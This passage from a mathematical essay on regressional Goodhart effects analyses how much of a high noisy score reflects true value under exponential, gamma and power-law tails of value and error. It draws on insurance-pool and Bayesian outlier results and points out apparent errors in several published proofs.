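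For proposals above a cutoff t, the density of V is proportional to f_V(v)·P(X ≥ t − v). Dividing by P(X ≥ t), which does not depend on v, leaves a weight that tends to e^(λv). The mean true value of the accepted proposals therefore tends to the same tilted mean as before. Rare, enormous values of V do not change this limit if E[e^((λ+ε)V)] is finite for some ε > 0, which means that the tail of V decays faster than the noise's tail by some margin in the exponential rate. Normal and bounded true values satisfy this condition.

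### Exponential value with normal noise

Exchanging value and error gives the mirror case. If V is exponential with rate λ_V and X is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_X², the expected error in a high score tends to λ_V·σ_X², and

m(t) ≈ t − λ_V·σ_X²

True value therefore grows point for point with the score, after a fixed deduction.

Suppose λ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2, so errors again have twice the standard deviation of true values. The deduction is then 4 points, so a proposal rated 10 has an expected true value of 6, and one rated 100 has an expected true value of 96. If true value were normal with the same mean and variance, the estimates would be 2.8 and 20.8. A funder who observed only the variances could not choose between the two sets of estimates, which differ by a factor of more than four at the higher score.

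At high scores, true value is nearly normal with mean t − λ_V·σ_X² and standard deviation σ_X, so the remaining uncertainty does not depend on the score. The approximation fails at low scores, where subtracting λ_V·σ_X² brings the estimate close to zero or below, because exponential values cannot be negative. At a score of 4 in the example, the subtraction gives 0, but the expected true value is 1.6.

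A fixed deduction also changes how scores of different precision compare. In Neyman's example of precise and noisy trials, the ministry multiplies the results by 0.5 and 0.1. If quality were exponential with rate 1 instead of normal, it would subtract 1 from a high result in a precise trial and 9 from a high result in a noisy one. A noisy result of 18 and a precise result of 10 would then both give an estimate of 9, whereas the normal model gives 1.8 and 5. Tripling the size of the errors multiplies the deduction by nine, but a noisy result can still rank above a precise one if it is extreme enough.

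### Gamma pairs

A gamma distribution with shape a and rate λ has density proportional to v^(a−1)·e^(−λv), which is an exponential multiplied by a power of v. When a is a whole number, the variable is a sum of a independent exponentials with rate λ.

Let V have shape a and X have shape b, with the same rate. The exponential factors multiply to e^(−λt), which does not contain v, and the density of V given U = t is proportional to

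v^(a−1)·(t − v)^(b−1)

In terms of the share V/U, this is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the same at every score. Its mean is a/(a + b), so m(t) = t·a/(a + b) exactly, and its variance is

ab / ((a + b)²·(a + b + 1))

If a proposal's true value is the sum of three exponential benefits and its score adds one exponential error with the same rate, three quarters of any score is true value on average. But for one proposal in eight, at every score level, more than half of the score is error.

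Equal shapes always give a recovered fraction of one half, but the mix of value and error in a typical proposal depends on how large the shapes are. With a = b = 1, the beta distribution is the uniform split of the exponential pair. With a = b = 10, the share has a standard deviation of 0.11, so most proposals are close to half value and half error. With a = b = 0.1, the density is concentrated near 0 and 1, and 81% of proposals are either more than 90% value or more than 90% error. All three pairs have exponential-type tails with equal rates, so the typical mix depends on the power factor, which has a negligible effect on how fast the tail falls compared with e^(−λt).

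A constant in front of either tail, by contrast, has no effect on the limit. Suppose only 1% of proposals have any value, exponential with rate 1, and errors are exponential with rate 1. The recovered fraction still tends to one half. A worthless proposal scores t only if its error is exactly t, but a valuable one can reach t through any split between value and error, and the range of possible splits grows with t. This growth outweighs the odds of 99 to 1 against value only at high scores. At a score of 10, only 9% of proposals have any value, and m(t) is 0.46. At a score of 100, half of them do, and m(t) is about 25. A funder with a realistic number of proposals would again never get near the limit.

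If the rates differ, the component with the heavier tail makes up nearly all of a large score, as it does for exponentials. When δ = λ_V − λ_X > 0, the conditional density of V tends to a gamma density with shape a and rate δ as t grows, so m(t) levels off at a/δ. The shape of the noise affects how quickly m(t) approaches this limit but not the limit itself. When δ < 0, m(t) approaches t − b/|δ|.

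### Insurance pools with gamma losses

Denuit and Robert prove the corresponding results for insurance pools with any number of members. If every loss has a gamma distribution with the same rate, members pay in proportion to their shape parameters. If one member has the smallest rate, that member's share of the payments approaches 100% as the total loss grows. If several members tie for the smallest rate, they split nearly all of a large total in proportion to their shape parameters, and everyone else's share approaches zero.

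Tilting gives the size of a component's contribution as well as its share. If a component has shape a and a rate that exceeds the smallest rate by δ, its expected contribution tends to a/δ as the total grows.

Insurance losses usually consist of a random number of claims, and equal rates may then not be enough for a proportional split. Denuit and Robert find that equal rates are enough when the number of claims is binomial, and therefore bounded. If the number is Poisson, the claim sizes must also have the same shape. Otherwise, the member with the largest shape takes the whole total in the limit.

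In the funder example, suppose a proposal delivers a Poisson number of benefits and the reviewer makes a Poisson number of mistakes, all with gamma-distributed sizes. If benefits and mistakes have the same size distribution, and there are three benefits for every mistake on average, then three quarters of every score is true value. If the sizes have the same rate but benefits have shape 2 and mistakes have shape 1, the recovered fraction is 1, however many mistakes the reviewer makes on average.

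A very large total comes from unusually many terms as well as from large terms. The density of such a total contains, besides e^(−λt), a factor that grows roughly like e^(c·t^(α/(α+1))), where α is the shape of the individual terms and c is a constant. The power of t in that factor's exponent is 2/3 for α = 2 and 1/2 for α = 1, so the total with the larger shape eventually has a far heavier tail, even though both decay at the same exponential rate.

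Negative binomial claim counts are even more sensitive. Denuit and Robert obtain a proportional split when the members share the same claim sizes and the same parameter controlling how fast large claim counts become rare. The chance of n claims falls roughly geometrically with n, so a difference in that parameter changes the exponential rate of the total loss.

### Equal rates with a split between items

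Gamma densities have the form v^(a−1)·e^(−λv) with a > 0, so the power of v is always above −1. If another density has a power below −1, the weighted density f_V(v)·e^(λv) has a finite integral even when V and X decay at the same rate, and most of the probability moves to the two ends of the interval from 0 to t.

Chen and colleagues study tails of this kind, which they call convolution-equivalent. The sum of two independent copies exceeds t about 2E[e^(λX)] times as often as one copy, a finite factor. Their main example is the inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes how long a randomly fluctuating quantity with an upward drift takes to reach a fixed level. In its simplest version, the density falls like v^(−3/2)·e^(−v/2).

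Their theorem concerns a portfolio of n independent losses with the same distribution, and a hedging portfolio whose losses may depend on the first to a limited degree. Let X_k be any one loss in the first portfolio and β a positive whole number. Given that both totals are large, the average of X_k^β is approximately t^β/n. Neither the strength of the dependence nor the size of the second total affects this limit.

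For a pair, β = 1 gives the familiar mean of t/2, and β = 2 gives a mean square of t²/2. The mean square would be t²/4 if every proposal were half value and half error, and it is t²/3 under the uniform split. With a mean of t/2, a mean square of t²/2 requires the share of true value to be almost always close to 0 or 1, so in the limit half the selected proposals are almost entirely value and the other half almost entirely error.

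As scores rise, the proposals separate slowly into those that are mostly true value and those that are mostly noise. For the inverse Gaussian pair, direct calculation shows that about a fifth of proposals rated 100 still have a true-value share between 10% and 90%, although fewer than one proposal in 10²³ reaches that score.

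## Pareto pairs with the same tail index: a split by tail constants

With power-law tails, proposals separate into those that are mostly value and those that are mostly error at much lower scores than with inverse Gaussian tails. Value and error can also have different distributions. If both tails have the same index α, the tail constants c_V and c_X determine what fraction of the top proposals are rated highly because of their true value. These heavy tails differ by a constant factor, which is one of the cases that Thomas and Kwa's theorems leave open.

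### Two peaks and an empty middle

Let V and X be non-negative, with

P(V > v) ≈ c_V·v^(−α) and P(X > x) ≈ c_X·x^(−α)

for large v and x. Suppose also that the densities are regular enough to follow these tails, so that f_V(v) ≈ α·c_V·v^(−α−1), and likewise for X. The density of V given U = t is proportional to f_V(v)·f_X(t − v). To see where this product is large, pick a level a that value and error both rarely exceed, and take a score t far above it.

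When the true value v is between 0 and a, the error t − v is within a small percentage of t, so f_X(t − v) is close to f_X(t). These values have a total weight of about f_X(t) ≈ α·c_X·t^(−α−1).

For true values between t − a and t, the error is of ordinary size and f_V(v) is close to f_V(t). The total weight of this range is about f_V(t) ≈ α·c_V·t^(−α−1).

In between, value and error both exceed a, and one of them is at least t/2. A power-law density at t/2 is about 2^(α+1) times its value at t, so the weight of the middle is at most about

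2^(α+1)·[f_X(t)·P(V > a) + f_V(t)·P(X > a)]

We can make both probabilities as small as we like by raising a, so the middle is negligible next to the two ends when t is large enough.

The weights of the two ends are in the ratio c_X to c_V, because the powers of t cancel. True value is therefore the large term with probability

p = c_V/(c_V + c_X)

and error is the large term with probability 1 − p. The density of V given U = t is approximately

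(1 − p)·f_V(v) + p·f_X(t − v)

The first part is the distribution of true value before anyone rated the proposal. The second is a mirror image of the error distribution, just below t.

The share V/t lies between 0 and 1, and for large t it is almost always close to 0 or 1. Its mean therefore tends to p, so m(t) ≈ pt and the recovered fraction is p. This holds for every α > 0, even when α ≤ 1 and V has an infinite mean. It also holds when errors can be negative, because a value far above t would need an equally extreme negative error, and two extreme terms are much rarer than one.

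Since p does not depend on t, a higher rating does not make a top proposal more likely to be good, only better if it is good.

### The same one fifth as in a Gaussian pair

A Pareto variable with minimum value b has the tail (b/x)^α, so its tail constant is b^α. Suppose true value has minimum 1 and error has minimum 2. Errors are then distributed like true values multiplied by 2, and

p = 1/(1 + 2^α)

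If α > 1 and a funder accepts every proposal rated t or more, the accepted proposals have a mean rating of about αt/(α − 1) and a mean true value of about p times that.

| Tail index α | Recovered fraction p | Mean rating above cutoff t | Mean true value above cutoff t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 3t | 0.78t |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2t | 0.40t |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.5t | 0.17t |

Doubling the errors multiplies their tail constant by 2^α, so it lowers the recovered fraction more when the tails are thinner (larger α). In a Gaussian pair, doubling the errors multiplies their variance by 4, whatever the score. A Gaussian pair with a signal standard deviation of 1 and an error standard deviation of 2 therefore has a recovered fraction of 0.20, the same as the Pareto pair with α = 2.

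The true values of the selected proposals are still distributed very differently in the two pairs. In the Gaussian pair, nearly every proposal rated 100 has a true value between 18 and 22. In the Pareto pair, direct integration gives a mean of 21.8, but 78% of the proposals rated 100 have a true value below 10 and 20% have one above 90. Only one in 200 has a true value between 15 and 30. The median is 1.7, only slightly above the median of 1.4 among all proposals. A funder who backs ten such proposals should expect two excellent ones and eight ordinary ones, and has about a one in ten chance of getting no excellent ones.

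The two pairs also differ in how reliably ratings rank the top proposals. In the Gaussian pair, a proposal rated 200 has a true value of about 40 and is almost certainly better than one rated 100. In the Pareto pair, the probability that it is better is only about 52%. It is better if its own rating comes from true value, which happens one time in five. If both ratings come from error, the two proposals are equally likely to be better.

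The separation is already visible at scores that a large funder would meet:

| Score t | Proposals rated t or more | m(t)/t | Proposals at that score with a true-value share between 25% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 32% | 36% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,900 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 20% | 0.007% |

More than a third of the proposals combine substantial value with substantial error at a score of 10, but almost none do at 100. The share of these mixed proposals falls like t^(−α) as the score t grows, because a high score requires only one large term while a mixed proposal requires two, and each large term has a probability of order t^(−α).

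### Why constants matter here

With Pareto tails, leaving only 1% of proposals with any value divides c_V by 100. If value and error had the same distribution before the change, p falls from 1/2 to 1/101. With exponential tails, the recovered fraction stayed at one half after the same change, because a constant factor in front of either tail had no effect on it.

In an exponential pair, the range of possible splits between value and noise grows with the score and eventually outweighs the rarity of valuable proposals. In a Pareto pair, a high score is likely to be either nearly all value or nearly all noise, so nothing offsets that rarity, however high the score. A funder who works with heavy tails therefore needs to know how common valuable proposals are, as well as how good the best ones can be.

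Denuit and Robert prove a more general version for insurance pools, in which each member's loss is the sum of a random number N_i of claims. If a total loss s is very large, member i's expected loss is approximately

s · E[N_i]·c_i / (sum of E[N_j]·c_j over all members)

where c_i is the tail constant of that member's claims. Two members with exactly one claim each give p. The theorem requires claim sizes with decreasing densities and a common tail index above 1. The tails may include a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm, provided that all members share it up to a constant. The number of claims must have a light tail, in the sense that E[e^(εN_i)] is finite for some ε > 0.

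The formula uses only the average number of claims, whereas for gamma claims the distribution of that number mattered too. A very large total of power-law claims comes from one enormous claim, and a member who makes three claims on average is three times as likely to make it as a member who averages one. In the funder's example, suppose a proposal delivers three benefits on average, the reviewer makes one mistake on average, and all sizes have the same Pareto distribution. The recovered fraction is then three quarters, even if the number of benefits is Poisson and the number of mistakes is negative binomial.

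Their proof uses size-biasing. With V* the size-biased version of V and X* that of X, the share of true value is

m(t)/t = A/(A + B)

where A is E[V] times the density of V* + X at t, and B is E[X] times the density of V + X* at t. V* has index α − 1, so it dominates the sum V* + X. The density of that sum at t is therefore close to the density of V* alone, which is t·f_V(t)/E[V]. This makes A ≈ t·f_V(t) and, in the same way, B ≈ t·f_X(t), so the share tends to p.

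One step of the published proof is wrong, though the result still holds. Denuit and Robert say that a sum of claims with decreasing densities also has a decreasing density, but the density of the sum of two exponential claims starts at zero and rises. The proof depends only on the far tail, where the density of a sum of n power-law claims is close to n times the density of one claim.

### How fast the mean approaches its limit

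At a score of 100, the example with α = 2 still had a recovered share of 22% instead of 20%. A theorem by Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert (2025), in *Conditional expectations given the sum of independent random variables*, supplies the next term for thinner power laws. Rearranged in the notation used here, it is

m(t) ≈ pt + (1 − p)·E[V] − p·E[X] + p(1 − p)(α + 1)·(E[X] − E[V])

The corrections account for the ordinary-sized part of a high rating. When the rating is high because of a large error, the proposal's true value is still ordinary and averages E[V]. When it is high because of a large value, the error is ordinary and averages E[X], which reduces the value needed to reach t. The last term adjusts the odds between these two cases. If errors are larger than values on average, it shifts the odds toward large values, because they get more help from the other part of the rating in reaching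 t.

The theorem assumes positive variables whose densities satisfy f_V ≈ c·f_X for large arguments, so that p = c/(1 + c). The densities must also be "asymptotically smooth", meaning that reducing a large argument by 1% raises the density by about (α + 1)%. The density's index, α + 1, must exceed 3, so the tail index α must exceed 2.

For Pareto minimums of 1 and 2 with α = 3, the corrections add up to 1.6, and the formula gives m(100) = 12.7, compared with 11.1 from pt alone. Kelley's formula, with k = 0.2, gives 20.6. Its slope is too steep because it depends on the ratio of the variances, which is 4, rather than the ratio of the tail constants, which is 8.

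The smoothness and proportionality conditions are enough for the leading term pt, but the corrections also require the ratio f_V/f_X to approach c faster than 1/t. For example, suppose we subtract each Pareto variable's minimum so that both variables start at zero. Every score then falls by 3 and every true value by 1, so the exact conditional mean at t is the old m(t + 3) minus 1. The formula applied directly to the shifted variables is too low by p(1 − p)(α + 1), or 0.40 when α = 3, because the shifted densities meet the smoothness and proportionality conditions but their ratio approaches c only at the rate 1/t.

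When tails are thinner, expected true value may become roughly proportional to the score only at very high scores. An example by Denuit and colleagues uses two distributions of the same Pareto type with tail index 6, one stretched by a factor of 2, so c = 1/64 and p = 1/65. If true value is the smaller variable, the corrections add up to about 0.85, which exceeds pt until the score reaches about 55. Only about one score in 400 million is that high. Below that level, the expected true value of a high-scoring proposal is mostly what any proposal would have, and the share m(t)/t is more than twice its limit.

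### Conflicting information in Bayesian statistics

Bayesian statisticians encountered the two-peaked density while studying outliers. In their terms, the distribution of V before the review is the prior, the rating is an observation, and the density of V given U = t is the posterior. A very high rating conflicts with a prior under which proposals that valuable are extremely rare. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review how heavy-tailed models handle such conflicts, starting with the funder's case of a single observation of a single unknown quantity.

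Researchers in this field usually want the model to discard an outlier automatically. Normal distributions don't allow this, because the posterior mean is a fixed fraction of the observation. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, give conditions under which the posterior returns to the prior. This happens for a single outlier if the error density is subexponential and the prior density becomes negligible relative to it at large values. The density of U at t is then close to f_X(t), so the outlier has little effect on the posterior.

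They also consider a tie. If f_V(x) ≈ a·f_X(x) for large |x| and some constant a > 0, the density of the score satisfies

f_U(t) ≈ (1 + a)·f_X(t)

Although they do not say so, this determines the masses of the two peaks. At any fixed true value v, the posterior density f_V(v)·f_X(t − v)/f_U(t) tends to f_V(v)/(1 + a) as t grows. Integrating this limit over v gives 1/(1 + a). The remaining mass, a/(1 + a), lies in the peak near t, which moves away as t grows. With a = c_V/c_X, this remaining mass equals p.

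The theorem does not require power laws. The two ends of the range from 0 to t account for the whole factor of 2 that defines a subexponential density, so the middle's contribution is negligible. The split between items therefore holds for any pair of subexponential densities in a constant ratio.

When the tails are in a constant ratio, a share a/(1 + a) of the posterior stays near the outlier even with one observation. Complete rejection requires the ratio to tend to 0. This does not support Andrade and Omey's conclusion, in their extension of the theorem to several observations, that the model rejects the outliers completely even when the ratio is constant.

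Tail indices have been linked to what O'Hagan called credence, the credibility of a source of information within a model. When the prior and the observation have tails of the same index, neither source dominates. The rating may then reflect either an excellent proposal or a badly mistaken reviewer, with odds of c_V to c_X. Reporting only the posterior mean pt would hide this, because almost no proposal with that rating has a true value near pt.

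These results take the scale of the errors as known. When a model must estimate the scale from the same data, a power-law error distribution no longer rejects outliers completely, even against a thin-tailed prior. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) reports this limitation for models with an unknown location and scale and for linear regression. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) combines a broad class of heavy-tailed errors with a prior on the regression coefficients that decays exponentially. The prior's tail is then always thinner than the errors' tail, so the two are never comparable. This suits an analyst who is sure that extreme observations are mistakes, but not a funder who hopes to find extraordinary proposals.

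### Correlation among the selected proposals

For pairs of exact power laws, the fifth theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang gives the correlation between true value and score among selected items. The densities have exponents γ for true value and β for noise, so the tail indices are γ − 1 and β − 1. Both exponents must exceed 3 so that the variances are finite. They find that as the cutoff rises, the correlation tends to 1 if true value has the heavier tail (γ < β). If the noise has the heavier tail, the correlation is negative and approaches 0, at different rates for γ − β below 2 and above 2.

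The theorem omits the case γ = β. The derivation below, which is not in the paper, covers it for a common tail index α > 2.

Above a high cutoff t, the ratio Y = U/t is approximately Pareto with minimum 1 and index α. Let B equal 1 if the rating comes from true value and 0 if it comes from error. Since p is the same at every high score, B is independent of Y, and V/t is approximately BY. The covariance of BY and Y is p·Var(Y), and the variance of BY is p·E[Y²] − p²·E[Y]². Substituting E[Y] = α/(α − 1) and E[Y²] = α/(α − 2) gives a correlation of

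√( p / (p + (1 − p)(α − 1)²) )

This correlation is a constant strictly between 0 and 1. For α = 3 and p = 1/2 it is 0.45, compared with 0.71 among all proposals if value and error have the same distribution. If α = 3 and the minimum is 1 for value and 2 for error, it is 0.17, compared with 0.45 before selection. As α falls towards 2, the correlation after selection approaches √p.

The correlation stays the same as the cutoff rises, because the spread of power-law scores and the spread of true values both grow in proportion to the cutoff. In a Gaussian pair, the scores cluster just above the cutoff and the correlation vanishes. The correlation is still a poor measure of the shortlist's quality, because the Pareto shortlist, unlike the Gaussian one, mixes excellent proposals with ordinary ones in proportions that no cutoff improves.

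The positive constant also shows that the published theorem has a sign error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the correlation for γ − β between 0 and 2 as −C times a shrinking factor, and they state that C is positive. But their formula for C has the same sign as γ − β − 1. With γ = 4.5 and β = 4, for example, C is negative, so the correlation is positive.

A direct argument confirms this. True value and score are positively correlated among the selected items if weighting the items by true value raises their average score. When the noise has the slightly heavier tail, most selected items score high because of noise, and their average score is about t·(β − 1)/(β − 2). If γ − β < 1, the few that score high because of true value account for nearly all of the weight. Their average score, weighted by true value, is about t·(γ − 2)/(γ − 3), which is larger than the unweighted average exactly when γ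 − β < 1.

| γ − β (tail index of V minus tail index of X) | Correlation among selected items as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|
| below 0 | tends to 1 |
| 0 | tends to a constant between 0 and 1 |
| between 0 and 1 | tends to 0 from above |
| between 1 and 2 | tends to 0 from below |
| above 2 | tends to 0 from below, at a different rate |

The negative correlations arise because an item with a lower true value needs a larger error to pass the cutoff, and power-law errors that exceed the required size do so by an average amount proportional to that size. Among passing items with ordinary true values, the worse ones therefore tend to score slightly higher. This effect may appear only at a very selective cutoff. In a numerical example with γ = 7, β = 3.5 and errors 256 times smaller than true values in standard deviation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang see it only when they keep about one item in four million.

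## Pareto pairs whose tail indices nearly match

Two power laws rarely have exactly the same tail index. Suppose large true values become rare slightly faster than large errors, so that the gap Δ = α_V − α_X is positive. The recovered fraction then falls to 0 as the score rises, however small the gap. Expected true value may still grow without limit, and for pure power laws it does whenever Δ is less than 1.

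### How the odds change with the score

As with equal indices, a very high rating almost always comes from one large term. The odds that this term is the true value are ρ(t) to 1, where

ρ(t) = f_V(t)/f_X(t) ≈ (α_V·c_V)/(α_X·c_X) · t^(−Δ)

With equal indices these odds were constant, but now they fall as the score rises. If the rating comes from error, the proposal's true value is ordinary and averages E[V]. If it comes from true value, that value is close to t. Weighting the two cases by their odds gives

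m(t) ≈ (E[V] + t·ρ(t)) / (1 + ρ(t))

Proposals with both a large value and a large error are too rare to change this average. The argument is the same as for equal indices, except that V, but not X, must now have a finite mean.

Since ρ(t) tends to 0, the denominator tends to 1, and

m(t) ≈ E[V] + t·f_V(t)/f_X(t)

The second term is a small chance multiplied by a very large value. The chance falls like t^(−Δ) and the value grows like t, so the term is proportional to t^(1−Δ).

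| Gap Δ | Second term | Expected true value at very high scores |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | grows like t^(1−Δ) | grows without limit, but its share of the score tends to 0 |
| exactly 1 | tends to k = (α_V·c_V)/(α_X·c_X) | tends to E[V] + k |
| above 1 | tends to 0 | tends to E[V] (full reversion) |

Denuit and colleagues use the size-biasing formula to prove these results for positive variables with finite means and regularly varying densities. V*, the size-biased version of V, has tail index α_V − 1, so its tail is heavier than the noise's when Δ < 1 and lighter when Δ > 1.

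The results also hold when many proposals have no value. If only 1% have any value, E[V] and the second term both fall to a hundredth of their size, but the power of t stays the same.

### A gap of one half

Let α_V = 2.5 and α_X = 2, with both tail constants equal to 1, so that value and error are both Pareto with minimum 1. Then ρ(t) = 1.25/√t and E[V] = 5/3, and the approximation becomes

m(t) ≈ 5/3 + 1.25·√t

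Exact integration gives the other columns of this table:

| Score t | Proposals rated t or more | m(t), exact | m(t), approximate | m(t)/t | Proposals at that score that are more than half true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 8,800 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 970,000 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 99 million | 125.1 | 126.7 | 1.3% | 1.2% |

As the score rises from 100 to 10,000, expected true value grows tenfold, but the chance that a proposal's score is mostly true value falls from 11.3% to 1.2%. A funder who backs ten proposals rated 100 has a 70% chance of getting at least one whose score is mostly true value. With ten proposals rated 10,000, the chance is 12%, but a success is worth about a hundred times as much. The higher average is therefore of little use to a funder who can back only a few proposals.

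If the funder accepts every proposal rated 100 or more, the mean true value of those proposals is 16.6. This exceeds m(100) because many of them score well above the cutoff.

The approximation is too high by about 1.56 at all three scores because it omits the denominator 1 + ρ(t). Dividing by it would lower the result by about t·ρ(t)², which in this example is 1.25² ≈ 1.56 at every score.

For Δ < 1, Denuit and colleagues expand m(t) around its leading term t·ρ(t), assuming asymptotically smooth densities, α_V > 2 and α_X > 1. When Δ is above 1/2, the largest correction is E[V]. When Δ is below 1/2, it is −t·ρ(t)², which grows in size with the score. Their theorem doesn't cover Δ = 1/2, where both corrections are constants. In the example, these constants are about 1.67 and −1.56, and they nearly cancel, leaving 0.10 when computed from unrounded values. The resulting approximation, 1.25·√t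 + 0.10, agrees with the exact values to within 0.02.

When the gap Δ between the indices is small, leaving out the denominator causes a large error. If α_V = 2.1 and α_X = 2, again with unit tail constants, the simple approximation gives an expected true value of 68 at a score of 100, but the correct figure is about 40. The share of true value then falls to 29% at a score of 10,000 and 21% at a score of a million, which only about one proposal in a trillion reaches. To halve the odds ρ(t), the score must be multiplied by 2^(1/Δ), or about 1,000 when Δ = 0.1. Over the range of scores a funder will see, such a pair behaves like one with equal indices, except that the recovered fraction falls slowly as the score rises.

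In Denuit and colleagues' formulas, expected value grows as t^(1−Δ) when the gap Δ is between 0 and 1 and as t when the indices are equal, so it grows more slowly with the gap. They remark the opposite, but they are right that, among positive gaps, a smaller one gives faster growth.

### The line at a gap of 1

The full-reversion theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) to vanish for some p > 1. For two power laws, this expression is proportional to t^(p−Δ), so such a p exists exactly when Δ > 1. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes this condition as noise being heavier by "more than a linear factor". For pure power laws, the theorem covers every case of full reversion, since at Δ = 1 the expected true value already converges to a limit above E[V].

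Denuit and colleagues prove that the expected true value m(t) also has a lower limit of at least E[V] if the error density is bounded and eventually decreasing, and the density of V near t becomes negligible compared with the density of the score. A proposal with a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach a given high rating. Smaller errors are more common once the error density is decreasing, so a high rating favours higher values, if only slightly.

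This bound applies only in the limit. When value and error are both positive, a proposal with a score near 0 has a true value near 0, well below average. But accepting everything above a cutoff does no worse than random selection, whatever the cutoff.

When Δ > 1, expected true value must fall somewhere as the score rises. Denuit and colleagues argue by contradiction that if m(t) always rose, it would climb from 0 toward E[V] and be less than E[V] at every score. But the average of m(U) over all proposals is E[V], so m(t) must exceed E[V] at some scores and then come back down. In one of their examples, where true value has tail index 4 and error has tail index 1, expected true value peaks at about the 91st percentile of scores and then declines.

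In an insurance pool, a member whose payment falls as the total loss rises could save money by exaggerating a loss. Actuaries call the absence of this incentive the no-sabotage condition. Denuit and colleagues therefore advise against pooling losses whose tail indices differ by more than 1. With a smaller gap, payments eventually rise with the total loss, but they can still fall at moderate totals. Denuit and colleagues find such a fall with a gap of only 0.2, in a pair where one density also contains a logarithmic factor.

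Two Pareto variables with the same minimum illustrate the boundary Δ = 1. The constant k then equals E[V], so expected true value approaches twice its unselected mean as selection becomes more extreme. With tail indices of 5 for true value and 4 for noise, expected true value rises towards its limit of 2.5. With indices of 2.5 and 1.5, it rises above its limit of 3.33, peaks at a score of about 64 (the 99.8th percentile) and then declines.

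Denuit and colleagues infer from plots that the second pair approaches its limit from above. Their expansion for the density of a sum confirms this. For minimum 1 and α_X > 1, it gives

m(t) ≈ 2·E[V]·(1 + (α_X + 1)(2 − α_X) / (α_X(α_X − 1)·t))

The correction is positive when α_X < 2 and negative when α_X > 2. Expected true value therefore approaches its limit from above only when the errors have infinite variance.

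Near the boundary, the three limits differ completely, but the values at realistic scores do not. With α_X = 2 and unit tail constants:

| α_V | Δ | E[V] | m(100) | m(10,000) | Limit of m(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.53 | 3.8 | 5.2 | none (grows without limit) |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.48 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.48 |

Even with 900 observations from an exact Pareto distribution with index 3, the estimated index has a standard error of 0.1. A funder with that much data could not tell which row applies, but would know that a proposal rated 100 has an expected true value of roughly 3.

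Reversion is faster when the gap is wider. For Δ between 1 and 2, the excess over E[V] still shrinks like t^(1−Δ). For Δ above 2, Denuit and colleagues obtain

m(t) ≈ E[V] + (α_X + 1)·σ_V²/t

This resembles the result for exponential noise with a small rate λ, where the excess was about λ·σ_V². Near t, a power-law density with tail index α_X falls at a proportional rate of (α_X + 1)/t, so it acts like exponential noise whose rate shrinks as the score rises, and the gain from selection shrinks too.

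### When true value has the slightly heavier tail

Exchanging value and error gives the mirror case. If true value has the heavier tail by a gap between 0 and 1, the recovered fraction is 1, but the expected error still grows without limit:

t − m(t) ≈ E[X] + t·f_X(t)/f_V(t)

With α_V = 2 and α_X = 2.5, the expected true value is 87.4 for a proposal rated 100 and about 9,875 for one rated 10,000. The average error grows from 12.6 to 125 points but falls from 12.6% to 1.3% of the score.

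About one in nine proposals rated 100 has a score that is mostly error, and most of the others have errors of only a few points. The funder would therefore gain more by checking for the bad proposal than by subtracting 12.6 points from all nine. Among proposals rated 10,000, only about one in 80 is mostly error, but mistaking it for a good one does far more harm.

If the tail index of true value is exactly 1 lower than that of the error, the expected error settles at a constant above E[X]. If it is more than 1 lower, the expected error returns to E[X], and a very high score overstates true value by no more than an average score does.

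### Equal indices with slowly varying factors

Two tails can have the same index and still fail to differ by a constant factor. Write the densities as

f_V(t) = L_V(t)·t^(−α−1) and f_X(t) = L_X(t)·t^(−α−1)

where L_V and L_X are slowly varying, meaning that doubling t leaves them almost unchanged when t is large. The odds are now ρ(t) = L_V(t)/L_X(t), and the share of true value at a high score is approximately

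m(t)/t ≈ L_V(t) / (L_V(t) + L_X(t))

If the ratio of the two factors tends to a constant, as it does for a pair with pure power-law tails, this share also tends to a constant. A logarithmic factor in one of the densities makes the share tend to 0 or 1 instead.

The log-gamma distribution, which describes a variable whose logarithm has a gamma distribution, contains such a factor. Its density is proportional to (ln x)^(λ−1)·x^(−α−1) for x above 1. It is an ordinary Pareto distribution when λ = 1, and the distribution of a product of two independent Pareto variables with the same index when λ = 2. A reviewer who multiplies two uncertain estimates could make errors of this kind.

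Suppose true value is Pareto with index 2 and minimum 1, while error is log-gamma with the same index and λ = 2. Then ρ(t) = 1/(2 ln t), and the share of true value is about

1/(1 + 2 ln t)

True value makes up an expected 5% of a score of 10,000 and 2.6% of a score of 100 million, which fewer than one proposal in 10¹⁴ reaches. The recovered fraction, which is the limit of this share as the score grows, is 0, but the share falls so slowly that expected true value grows almost as fast as the score. If the distributions of value and error are swapped, the share rises from 95% to 97.4% over the same range, and its limit is 1.

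When the true value's tail index exceeds the error's by exactly 1, a logarithmic factor determines whether expected true value reverts fully to its average at high scores. Denuit and colleagues give an example in which both variables are log-gamma. The true value has tail index 4, λ = 3 and an average of 2.37, and the error has tail index 3. As the score t increases, expected true value tends to 4.74, twice the average, if the error also has λ = 3. It returns to 2.37 if the error's λ is larger, and grows without limit, but only like a power of ln t, if the error's λ is smaller.

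The larger λ gives full reversion without meeting the condition that Kwa and colleagues state, because t^p grows faster than t times a logarithm for every p > 1. Thomas and Kwa note in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* that their proof works under a slightly weaker condition.

The recovered fraction may not exist at all if the ratio of the factors oscillates. Suppose that for large t

f_V(t)/f_X(t) = 2 + sin(√(ln t))

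The ratio oscillates between 1 and 3 forever, so the share of true value oscillates between 1/2 and 3/4. The share changes extremely slowly, reaching its lowest level at a score of about 4 billion and not returning to its highest until about 6 × 10²⁶. Accepting everything above a cutoff does not average out the oscillation, because most accepted scores lie within a small multiple of the cutoff, where the ratio has barely changed.

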